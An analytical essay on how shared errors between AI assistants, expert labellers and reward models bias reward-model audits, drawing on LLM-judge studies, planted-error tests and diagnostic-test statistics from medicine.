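Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. Each model scored every entry in its vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The researchers found that the underlying language models already differed in this way before any reward training.

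They then trained their own reward models from both base models on identical human comparisons. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Roughly 100,000 comparisons from another source removed most of it, but a gap remained between Qwen-based models and the other two families. A published pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their developers had used a method that preserves more of the base model.

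The experiments show that a reward model can retain tendencies from its base model after training on human preferences. If the assistant has the same base model, it may have those tendencies too. However, preferring "freedom" to "love" isn't an error, and one-word replies are very different from code.

### Self-preference

An assistant may be too lenient when it reviews an answer that it or a closely related model wrote. Many studies have reported that AI judges prefer their own answers even when these are wrong. But a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise other models' wrong solutions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question.

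Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5 percent of being better, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Some larger models still showed a real bias. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average probability was 62.0 percent, of which 19.3 points remained after the control.

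Most apparent self-preference is therefore a failure to recognise wrong answers, whoever wrote them. This is still a problem for an auditor, because an assistant with this weakness will approve wrong answers from any model that has the same gaps in knowledge. Goel and colleagues found evidence of this when nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy.

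Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't stop a model from favouring its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias.

### Difficulty, tempting answers and wrong labels

Two models may fail the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this on the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used (Garg worked on both studies). They estimated an ability $\theta_j$ for each model and a difficulty parameter $d_i$ for each item, so that the probability of a correct response was

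$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

where $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. They then looked for agreement beyond what this formula predicts. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

However, the estimate of difficulty comes from the models' own failures. If every model in the sample lacked the fact about links, a question about links would look hard, and the formula would attribute the models' shared errors to that difficulty. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess correlation among OpenAI's models until they added models from other developers to the analysis. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. They conclude that HuggingFace's models share some errors because of common origins, but that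 Helm's models are too alike to tell whether the same is true of them.

Hossain and colleagues' results also suggest that difficulty doesn't fully explain the shared errors. When they adjusted for how hard each RewardBench pair was for the open-weight judges, the correlation between the frontier judges' errors hardly changed. But this adjustment may be imperfect, because a pair that is hard for a small model may not be hard for a large one.

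When the assistant and the audited model both get an item wrong, the effect on the audit is the same whatever the cause. But the cause affects which remedy will work, because a different assistant may help if the error comes from one model's weakness, but won't help if every model gets the item wrong.

Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, but Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues treat them as equally tempting when they calculate chance agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, and it was often an attractive one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a better baseline, the rate at which other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. The answer format can also create patterns. In *Where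 Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that the largest pattern among 24 models, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model.

Wrong labels can make accurate judges seem to share errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes mislabelled items in RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, and mistakes that later benchmarks copied from older datasets. Suppose 5 percent of a benchmark's pairwise labels are wrong, and several judges each err on 3 percent of items, independently of one another and of the label errors. Each judge will appear to be about 92 percent accurate, with errors that correlate at about 0.59. Hossain and colleagues measured nearly the same values for GPT, Claude and Grok, with 92 percent accuracy and an error correlation of 0.56.

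Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by reversing up to 10 percent of the labels at random, and the correlation barely changed. But they used open-weight judges with an accuracy of about 63 percent, whose own errors far outnumber any wrong labels. For judges that are right 92 percent of the time, wrong labels could account for most of the apparent errors. My example would also produce a correlation of about 0.13 between frontier and open-weight judges, nearly twice the measured 0.07, so label errors probably explain only part of the result.

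### Estimates, forecasts and critiques

Models' errors also correlate on questions without answer options. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, errors in different models' numerical estimates correlated at 0.59, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. A check of the answer key flagged 5.5 percent of items as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per item by only about 5 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

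Critiques seem to overlap less than answers to multiple-choice questions do. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best single model caught 71.6 percent of the errors planted in papers, and all the models together caught 83.3 percent. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that two reviews by the model that had produced the work covered 42.7 percent of known problems, while one review by that model and one by a different model covered 56.7 percent. This was still less than the two models would have covered if their errors had been independent.

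*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found less benefit from adding a second model in code review. The models it tested mostly detected the same bugs, and a second model added false alarms without finding many more bugs. In 19 of 150 code samples, none of the five models reported a problem.

The largest of these comparisons is in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which tested 11 models on 717 known issues in 200 mathematical papers. All 11 models found the same 32 issues and missed the same 72. If the models detected issues independently, no set of detection rates could produce both figures. Rates low enough for every model to miss a tenth of the issues would leave practically none that every model found. Differences in how hard the issues are to find could explain much of this pattern, as they could for exam questions.

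These studies compare critics with one another, not with reward models. A reward model might give Answer C a low score even if no critique model could name the flaw. But both seem likely to miss some kinds of flaw. The models in *K2-Horizon* were most likely to all miss an issue when it was in a paper's prose, such as a claim that went beyond what the mathematics supported. In a test in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), no system caught seven of the planted errors, all of which were deletions of information. The flaw in Answer C is also an omission, since no line of the code is wrong in itself but the step that resolves links is missing.

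## What shared errors do to a reward model's measured accuracy

If an expert's label repeats an assistant's error, a reward model that makes the same error is marked correct. Other wrong labels make correct verdicts count as errors. The accuracy measured in an audit is too high if the first case is more common, and too low if the second is.

### The agreement formula

Suppose every label has two possible values, such as "B is better" and "C is better". The audit counts a success when the audited model and the reference standard agree, which happens whenever both are right or both are wrong.

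Let $m$ be the audited model's error rate and $r$ the reference standard's. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on a share $m \times r$ of the items. The covariance of their errors, $c$, is the amount by which the actual share exceeds this. Then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = 1 - m - r + 2mr + 2c$$

The formula starts with all the items and subtracts those the model got wrong and those the reference got wrong. This subtracts an item twice if both got it wrong. Such items count as agreements, so the formula adds them back twice. Their share is $mr + c$, and doubling it gives the last two terms.

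The table covers 1,000 items, with a model that is wrong on 20 percent of them and a reference that is wrong on 10 percent. It shows the results when the errors are independent, when $c$ is 0.03, and when the model repeats every error in the reference.

| | Independent errors | $c = 0.03$ | Maximum overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 750 | 800 |
| Only the model wrong | 180 | 150 | 100 |
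| Only the reference wrong | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| **Measured accuracy** | **74%** | **80%** | **90%** |

The error correlation is $c$ divided by $\sqrt{m(1-m)\,r(1-r)}$, which is 0.12 here. The model's true accuracy is 80 percent in every column. The measured accuracy in the middle column matches it only by coincidence, because 50 wrong labels count correct model answers as errors and another 50 count incorrect answers as correct.

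Measured accuracy is too high if the model shares more than half of the reference's errors, and too low if it shares less than half. It differs from true accuracy by at most the reference's error rate, so in this example measured accuracy must lie between 70 and 90 percent. A flawless model would have a measured accuracy of 90 percent. A model could exceed that only if the reference shared more than half of the model's errors.

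A 10 percent error rate is plausible for expert labels. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, cites disagreement between expert interpreters of up to 25 percent in some medical research. If two experts disagree on a quarter of binary labels, one of them is wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate is at least 12.5 percent.

With more than two possible answers, shared errors inflate the score only when the model and the reference make the same mistake.

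### When the weaker model ranks first

Shared errors rarely affect two reward models equally. This matters because auditors often want to know which of two models is better, and a bias that affected both equally would do little harm to that comparison. Suppose the reference is again wrong on 10 percent of items. One model is truly 80 percent accurate, and its errors have a covariance of 0.06 with the reference's. The other is truly 84 percent accurate, and its errors are independent of the reference's.

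| | Model related to the assistant | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 84% |
| Share of items that both model and reference get wrong | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| Measured accuracy | 86% | 77.2% |

The worse model appears to lead by 8.8 points. When a model repeats a wrong reference label, its error is scored as correct, and one fewer of its correct answers is scored as an error. For a given true accuracy, each extra shared error therefore raises the model's measured score by two items. The measured gap between two models equals the true gap plus twice the difference in their shared errors. Here the true gap is 4 points, so the ranking reverses if the weaker model's shared errors exceed the stronger model's by more than 2 percent of the items.

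If both models' errors had been independent of the reference's errors, their measured accuracies would have been 74 and 77.2 percent. The measured gap would have been slightly smaller than the true one, but the models would have been ranked in the right order.

Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, found the same pattern when they simulated comparisons between two medical tests. In realistic settings, an imperfect reference biased the measured difference between the tests fairly little. The bias was strong only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's errors and the other test's did not. They also found that when simulated studies had evaluated the two tests against different references, ignoring this exaggerated the gap between the tests. An auditor who compares two reward models' published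 scores runs the same risk if the experts behind the two scores used different assistants.

Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models' errors correlate much more strongly with each other, even across companies, than with the errors of small open-weight models. If experts adopt some of a frontier assistant's errors, their labels could favour frontier reward models from any developer over small ones.

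### Better labels, worse audit

An assistant can remove more than half of the experts' wrong labels, add no new ones, and still make an audit of the reward model less accurate. So label accuracy alone is not enough to judge an assistant by.

Suppose unaided experts mislabel 120 of 1,000 items. The audited model, truly 80 percent accurate, repeats 48 of those errors and gets the other 72 items right. Its 48 errors are scored as correct and its 72 right answers as wrong, so its measured accuracy is 77.6 percent. If the experts then use an assistant with the same blind spots as the model, it helps them correct all 72 errors that the model doesn't share and none of the 48 that it does.

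| | Unaided experts | Assisted experts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels per 1,000 | 120 | 48 |
| Wrong labels that the model repeats | 48 | 48 |
| Measured accuracy (truth: 80%) | 77.6% | 84.8% |
| Error in the audit | −2.4 points | +4.8 points |

The audit's error has doubled and changed direction. The direction matters to anyone using the audit to decide whether to train with the reward model, because underrating the model may waste some work, but overrating it may lead other models to learn its errors.

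The example is extreme, since no real assistant will split the errors so neatly. It also leaves out an advantage of the assisted labels. The audit could be off by up to 12 points with 12 percent of labels wrong, but by at most 4.8 points with 4.8 percent wrong. An auditor who knows nothing about how the errors overlap has good reason to prefer the assisted labels. One with evidence that the unaided experts' errors are nearly independent of the model's may have reason to keep the unaided labels, or to report both results.

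### An example from typhoid testing

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because many diseases have no perfect test. They usually report sensitivity (the share of real cases that a test detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease who test negative) instead of a single accuracy score.

The usual reference test for typhoid is blood culture, which tries to grow the bacteria from a patient's blood. It detects only about half of cases but almost never reports typhoid in someone who doesn't have it. In *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015) calculated how accurate a hypothetical new test would appear when measured against blood culture. In their example, 20 percent of patients have typhoid, and the new test actually detects 80 percent of them and clears 90 percent of the rest.

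Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have typhoid. A new test detects 160 of them, and blood culture, the study's reference standard, detects 100. If the two tests err independently, the new test detects 80 of the 100 cases that culture found, and the study correctly reports a sensitivity of 80 percent. But the tests might both miss cases for the same reason, such as a blood sample that contains very few bacteria. If their errors correlate at 0.4 among patients with typhoid, the new test detects 96 of the cases that culture found and only 64 of the 100 that it missed. The study then reports a sensitivity of 96 percent, although the new test still detects only 160 of the 200 cases.

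The same example shows how errors in the reference can lower a test's measured accuracy even when the test is right. When the errors are independent, the new test finds 80 real cases that culture missed, and the study counts all of them as false alarms. Its measured specificity falls from 90 to 82.2 percent. A reward model's measured accuracy falls in the same way when it detects a flaw the experts overlooked.

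Storey and colleagues also tried a second reference, a hypothetical test with a sensitivity and specificity of 85 percent. Against this reference, the new test's measured sensitivity was 51 percent with independent errors and 78.6 percent when the errors correlated at 0.7 both in patients with typhoid and in those without it. The 78.6 percent figure is close to the true sensitivity only because two biases nearly cancel. At the same correlation, the new test's measured specificity was 98.3 percent, more than 8 points too high. An auditor who labels outputs as sound or flawed should therefore report the reward model's accuracy on each group separately, since one figure can be nearly correct while the other is badly inflated.

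Because no single typhoid test is good enough, Storey and colleagues recommend combining several into a composite reference that all researchers would share. They advise leaving out new tests, even promising ones, that researchers may later want to evaluate against it, because including them would bias the results.

### When the audited model helps make the labels

That advice guards against incorporation bias, which arises when the test under study helps form the reference. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, give an example from a study of scans for detecting blocked or broken shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference was the neurosurgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at the scans. Pavlou and colleagues consider this reference reasonable because no independent standard existed, but it makes the scans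 look more accurate than they are.

Incorporation bias differs from diagnostic review bias, which arises when the people interpreting the reference already know the result of the test under study. In a reward-model audit, incorporation bias would occur if the audited model's verdict counted towards the label, and review bias would occur if the experts saw the model's score before labelling. An assistant built on the audited model can cause both.

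Keeping the audited model's output away from the experts prevents these two problems, but the experts and the model can still make the same errors. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 33 of them, the labels came from people reading the same images as the AI, and in one more the source of the labels was unclear. Alkhattab and Bokhary found no study with incorporation bias, where the AI's output enters the labels. The AI and the human readers could still miss the same lesions, because some lesions don't show up on the image.

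Figures from a study that compared dental X-rays with tissue from human cadavers illustrate how shared errors can inflate measured accuracy. Readers of a single digital X-ray detected 27 percent of the confirmed lesions. Suppose an AI flags 90 percent of the lesions such readers report and 2 percent of the places where they report none. Of 100 real lesions, the readers see 27. The AI finds about 24 of those and one or two of the other 73, so its true sensitivity is about 26 percent. A study that used the readers as its reference standard would report 90 percent.

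This scenario doesn't describe any particular system. It assumes that the AI does no better on lesions the readers missed than its rate of extra flags would suggest, but a good system might detect signs that people overlook. Still, in the review, one commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3 percent against people reading the same X-rays and 47.9 percent against three-dimensional scans read by specialists who hadn't seen its results. The first study used only 20 X-rays and the second 334, from different groups of patients, so Alkhattab and Bokhary rightly avoid attributing the whole difference to the reference.

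Reward-model audits usually resemble the 33 studies, because the expert, the assistant and the audited model all read the same response. If a response omits a fact that would expose its error, all three may miss the error even if none of them influences the others. Running the code or checking a claim against an outside record adds information that wasn't in the response.

### Labels made with the model's own suggestions

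*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much a model's score rises when the reference labels come from people it helped. In the study, 410 crowd workers labelled excerpts from community conversations. Most of the experiment used 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Five people read each excerpt and marked which of 20 themes it contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. A theme was included in an excerpt's reference labels if at least three of the five chose it.

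Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's suggested themes either below the text (with or without a note that they came from AI) or already highlighted in the form. Another group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers then scored each model with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

| Model tested | Score against unaided labels | Score against labels made with its own suggestions |
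|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The two columns used the same model answers with different labels. A majority of workers chose 40 percent of GPT-4's themes when they hadn't seen its suggestions, and between 81 and 87 percent when they had. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them.

The workers also agreed with one another more when the form highlighted GPT-4's proposed themes in advance. All five chose 38 percent of those themes, compared with 8 percent without the highlighting. As with the teaching experts in the study by Dong and colleagues, the higher agreement doesn't show that the labels were better, because everyone had seen the same suggestions.

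The results for individual themes could also have misled anyone studying the conversations. Unaided workers found people "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, making it one of the rarest themes, while workers shown GPT-4's suggestions below the text found it in 19.

Schroeder and colleagues describe the higher scores as inflated, and most of the increase probably is. But the task is subjective and has no independent answer key, so the experiment can't show how much of the change was for the worse. Workers choosing among 20 themes may have forgotten some that applied, and a suggestion could have reminded them. The workers also had no special expertise, and the researchers suggest that experts might be harder to sway.

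Few careful auditors would use the audited model as the assistant. The most useful figure for an audit with another developer's assistant would be Llama's score against labels made with GPT-4's suggestions, but the published comparison scores each model only against labels made with its own suggestions. Llama would probably have scored somewhat higher against the GPT-4-assisted labels than against the unaided workers' labels. The two models' themes matched each other with an F1 of 0.62, considerably better than either model's themes matched the unaided workers', so Llama would also have made many of GPT-4's suggestions.

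AI help can also raise agreement among experts, even when they reject some of the AI's mistakes. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, agreement between radiologists on whole examinations rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used the tool. A majority of the radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions and were right on 76 of them. This is reassuring, but it doesn't cover the AI errors they accepted, which are the ones that would distort an audit.

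### An AI with a vote on its own answers

A recent dispute in veterinary medicine shows how easily an AI's output can become part of the reference it is judged against. In *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists and state-of-the-art commercial AI*, Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues (2025) had 11 specialist radiologists and a widely used program, SignalRAY, assess X-rays from 50 cats and dogs. Each radiologist reported on about half of the animals. The researchers had no surgery or laboratory results to show whether an animal was normal or abnormal for each possible finding, such as an enlarged heart. Instead, they took a vote among the program and the radiologists who had assessed that animal. If at least half voted "abnormal", they treated that as the correct answer.

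The program was 90.2 percent accurate, behind only the best radiologist at 91.0 percent. Ndiaye and colleagues concluded that it performs almost as well as the best veterinary radiologist.

In a commentary published under the same title, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) objected that the reference should be independent of what it tests, and called the program's vote a form of circular logic. They also pointed out that 84 percent of the findings were normal, so a reader who called everything normal would have been right 84 percent of the time. The program detected 68.8 percent of the abnormalities, while the median radiologist detected more than 80 percent.

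The circularity gives the program an advantage only in close votes. Suppose five radiologists and the program assess an animal, and three votes for "abnormal" are enough. If exactly two radiologists call a finding abnormal, the program's vote decides the answer, so the program is counted as correct either way. If three or more do, the finding is abnormal however the program votes, and if one or none does, it is normal. The assessments were unanimous for almost half of the findings, so the program's vote made no difference to those.

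The commentary's objection applies to the radiologists too, because each of them also voted on the reference answers used to score them. The vote inflated everyone's measured accuracy, which makes the absolute figures unreliable but may have distorted the ranking less. Under Menten and Lesaffre's result, the worst case would have been a panel that included the program and excluded the radiologists it was compared with. The researchers could have stopped readers' own votes from inflating their scores, without collecting more data, by comparing each reader with the majority of the others. That would not have corrected mistakes that most of the readers shared.

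Benchmarks for reward models can reproduce this situation by accident. If a panel of AI judges supplies the labels and a reward model tested later is related to one of the judges, that model is scored against labels that the related judge helped set. Competing models may have no related judge on the panel.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

Experts' time is expensive, so an auditor may ask them to review only the items on which the audited model and the label disagree. When there are only two possible labels, exactly one of the model and the label is wrong on each of these items, and the expert can determine which. Reviewing the items on which they agree seems wasteful, because most of those are correct.

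Suppose the reviewers are perfect. They correct every label that was wrong where the model was right, and the model receives all the successes that it deserves. But nobody looks at the items that both got wrong, and these still count as successes. Measured accuracy after the review is therefore

$$\text{true accuracy} + \text{share of items that both got wrong}$$

For the model that is truly 80 percent accurate, with 10 percent of the original labels wrong, the results are as follows.

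| Items that both got wrong, per 1,000 | Measured accuracy before review | Measured accuracy after perfect review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (independent errors) | 74% | 82% |
| 50 | 80% | 85% |
| 80 | 86% | 88% |
| 100 | 90% | 90% |

The review helps a great deal when the errors are independent. In the second row, however, it makes a correct figure 5 points too high, even though the reviewers made no mistakes and corrected half of the wrong labels. The original labels contained equal numbers of errors that raised and lowered the model's score, and the review removed only those that lowered it. In general, if the model shares more than a third of the reference's errors but not all of them, perfect review of the disagreements moves the measured accuracy further from the truth.

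The review also doesn't repair the ranking in the earlier example. The weaker model would measure 88 percent and the stronger one 85.6.

Reusing the corrected labels also biases comparisons towards the reward model whose disagreements were reviewed. For example, two reward models might both be 80 percent accurate, with errors independent of each other's and of the reference's. An auditor reviews the items where the first model disagrees with the reference, corrects the wrong labels and then tests both models on the corrected set. The only wrong labels left are ones that the first model agrees with, so its measured accuracy is 82 percent. The second model gets most of those items right but is marked wrong on them, so its measured accuracy is 78.8 percent.

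Real reviewers make mistakes, and an assistant may bias those mistakes in one direction. If the assistant shares the audited model's weaknesses, it will tend to agree with the model where the model is wrong. In the case with independent errors, the model alone is wrong on 180 items. If reviewers wrongly agreed with it on a tenth of these, its measured accuracy would rise from 82 to 83.8 percent.

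Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. A laboratory compares a new test with an established one and uses a third test only on the samples where the first two disagree. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, calculated that the practice usually makes the new test look better than it is. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives special attention to the practice "and its associated problems" in its statistical guidance for makers of diagnostic tests.

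Researchers have continued to use the method despite these warnings. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test for Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis* compared two tests for sexually transmitted infections in Chinese hospitals and used DNA sequencing to decide between them when they disagreed. The tests disagreed about chlamydia in 11 urine samples, and sequencing supported the Xpert test in three. The paper then reported 100 percent sensitivity for Xpert on urine. An infection that both tests missed would not have been among the 11 samples, so it could not have lowered that figure.

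A third test may share a weakness with the first two. *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* reports that the new system and the reference method disagreed on 53 of 313 specimens. The researchers retested 52 of these with another genetic test, which agreed with the new system in 34 cases. They describe this third test as independent, but it used the same DNA preparation as before. If the preparation had failed to extract the bacteria's DNA, the third test would probably have missed the infection too. Similarly, an expert who rechecks a disputed label by rereading the same response with the same assistant could miss the same error again.

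Not every selective review has this bias. In OSReward, senior researchers reviewed the agent runs on which the human annotators disagreed. The reward models under test had no part in choosing those runs, so the review didn't systematically remove the labels that counted against them. When experts review only the items on which the audited model disagrees with the label, the remaining bias comes entirely from items on which the model and the label agree, and an auditor can measure that bias only by checking some of those items too.

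## How to test for shared errors

To find out how often the audited model and the reference standard are wrong together, an auditor needs items whose correct labels don't depend on the experts or their assistant, such as items with planted errors or checkable outcomes. Without such items, an auditor can still compare how much judges agree under different conditions, but the results depend on assumptions about the judges' shared errors.

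### Planted errors

Suppose an auditor plants one error in each of 100 outputs. Assisted experts judge the altered outputs, and the reward model scores each one alongside its original. The experts miss 20 of the errors. The reward model misses 30, scoring the altered output at least as high as the original. If these misses were independent, the experts and the reward model would have about six in common. If they have 15 in common, the correlation between their misses is 0.49, and the auditor can read those 15 outputs to look for a pattern. The experts should also judge unaltered outputs, because otherwise an expert who rejected everything would appear to have a perfect record.

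Litvak planted 100 errors in ten open-access psychology papers and asked AI review systems to find them. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting found the most (71), and the commercial tool Reviewer3 found the fewest (30). Together, the systems found 93. Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems.

Litvak concludes that the systems' mistakes are only partly correlated, and the jump from 71 to 93 supports this. But every system missed the same seven errors, which is too many to be a coincidence. If the eleven systems on the leaderboard had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500. All seven errors were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that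 statement, a reader can't rule out that they tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked, but no system flagged the omission.

The study didn't measure false alarms, so a system could score well by objecting to almost everything. Systems that caught more errors generally wrote more comments (512 for GPT-5.5 and 125 for Reviewer3).

AAAI, a major AI conference, added one AI-written review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers submitted for its 2026 meeting. In a larger test of shared errors, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026) had GPT-5.4 plant 783 errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference, then checked how many the review system found. A model given a single prompt found 43 percent. The full system, which examined each paper in five stages and then criticised its own draft review, found 64 percent.

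Two people also checked a random sample of 35 planted errors.

| Type of planted error | Found by the full system | Accepted as real errors by both checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Story (the problem and the main claim) | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Significance | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 64% | 22 of 35 |

The checkers agreed that nine of the 35 errors were too minor for a reviewer to mention, and they disagreed about another four. The system did worst on the two types of error that the checkers accepted least often, so some of its apparent misses may have been good judgment. An auditor who uses an AI to plant errors should have people check every one. Otherwise, some items with supposedly known answers will be mislabeled too.

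The system also left some of the errors it found out of its final review. The stage devoted to significance caught 53 percent of the planted significance errors, but the final review mentioned only 45 percent. An expert who reads only an assistant's final report would not see the errors that the assistant found but left out.

### Why planted errors may not resemble natural ones

A catch rate for planted errors depends on how hard the designer made them to find. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly every error. The later set was harder mainly because Litvak deleted text as well as inserting mistakes. When OpenAI's contractors prepared code for CriticGPT, they likewise favoured bugs that an existing critic sometimes missed. Catch rates on these sets don't measure what share of natural errors a system would catch.

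The mix of errors also matters. Litvak spread the planted errors evenly over a long list of types, but nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. Litvak considers estimating this from the errors that AI systems find in real papers. If the systems catch 10 percent of planted errors of some type and find five such errors in real papers, there are probably about 50. But this doesn't work for a type the systems never catch, because they will find none in real papers, however many there are.

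Planted errors can also be easier to find because they contradict the rest of the document. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, relied on such contradictions to make sure that each of 145 errors was detectable. For example, a sentence might be edited to say that accuracy fell as a network got deeper, while the paper's tables still showed it rising. The papers were newer than the tested models' training data, so the models couldn't have memorised the originals. With ordinary instructions, two older open-weight models found 12 percent of the errors, and both missed every reversed trend. When told to check the claims against the tables and figures, they found 22 percent of the errors.

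These are good precautions, but natural errors often produce no contradiction. Researchers who misunderstand a statistical method will probably misapply it throughout their paper, and only a reader who knows the method will notice. A test built from contradictions mostly measures how carefully a judge cross-checks. Assistants and reward models may share gaps in knowledge, which such a test would mostly miss.

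Using an AI to plant the errors makes this problem worse. In the AAAI test, GPT-5.4 planted the errors and GPT-5 searched for them. A model is unlikely to plant a mistake that it doesn't recognise as one, so the test will rarely include a blind spot that both models share. If neither model knew that `commonpath` ignores links, the one planting errors would not think of the flaw in Answer C. Auditors can partly avoid this by using real errors that people discovered later, such as the Linux bugs in the test of Sashiko, though these collections still leave out errors that nobody has noticed.

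### Outcomes that anyone can check

The auditor can test some natural outputs directly. If a program opens a file that it should refuse, it is wrong regardless of how the experts, the assistant and the reward model rated it. The auditor can then count the items on which the label and the reward model agree but the test contradicts them. A pass proves less than a failure, as with Answer C, which passed the test with `/safedir_old`.

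Computers can also check mathematical proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. The check establishes that the proof is valid, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the original theorem meant. For both code and proofs, the main limitation is that the results apply only to outputs a computer can check. Judges may share more errors on work where no such check exists.

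In breast screening, later diagnoses can reveal cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result but before the next screening. These cancers are found independently of the radiologists and AI that examined the mammogram.

The Swedish MASAI trial had already shown that radiologists with AI support found more cancers, but not whether they also missed more. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results, including interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI (confidence interval 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher). The trial therefore ruled out an increase of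 20 percent or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but didn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it.

This is some of the best evidence that experts with AI can outperform experts without it, because the later cancers didn't depend on either group's opinion. But like the trial's earlier results, these averages don't show which cancers both the radiologists and the AI missed.

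A British study shows how much a reference standard made by human readers can miss. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past examinations that radiologists had originally read without it. They then counted the cancers doctors had found over 39 months.

| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Share that the AI flagged |
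|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 876 | 91.3% |
| Between screenings | 336 | 25.0% |
| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

A study that counted only the cancers found at the original screening would have reported a sensitivity of 91 percent for the AI. Including the cancers found later lowers it to 54 percent, which is still higher than the first human reader's 43.7 percent on the same count. But the AI also missed most of the cancers that the original screening missed, and a reference standard based on that screening would have left them all out.

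A cancer found later was not necessarily missed at the original screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the original mammograms for 119 interval cancers in Switzerland. The radiologists saw no sign of cancer in 69 percent of the cases. Some of those tumours may not have existed yet, but the radiologists could also have overlooked signs that a better reader would see. The AI's successes need checking too, because in Kelly and colleagues' study it marked the exact lesion in only 58 percent of the interval cancers it flagged.

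An auditor can't always tell from later outcomes whether a reward model made an error. A well-reasoned forecast can turn out wrong, and the model may still have been right to score it above a lucky guess. Outcomes are most useful when the output already contained enough information to settle the question.

Outcomes can also take years to arrive. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies, most of them simulations on past mammograms, with about a million examinations in total. Screening with AI found almost exactly as many cancers as conventional reading, with a ratio of 1.01. But the analysis compares detection and recall rates, not cancers diagnosed later, so it can't show how many cancers both approaches missed.

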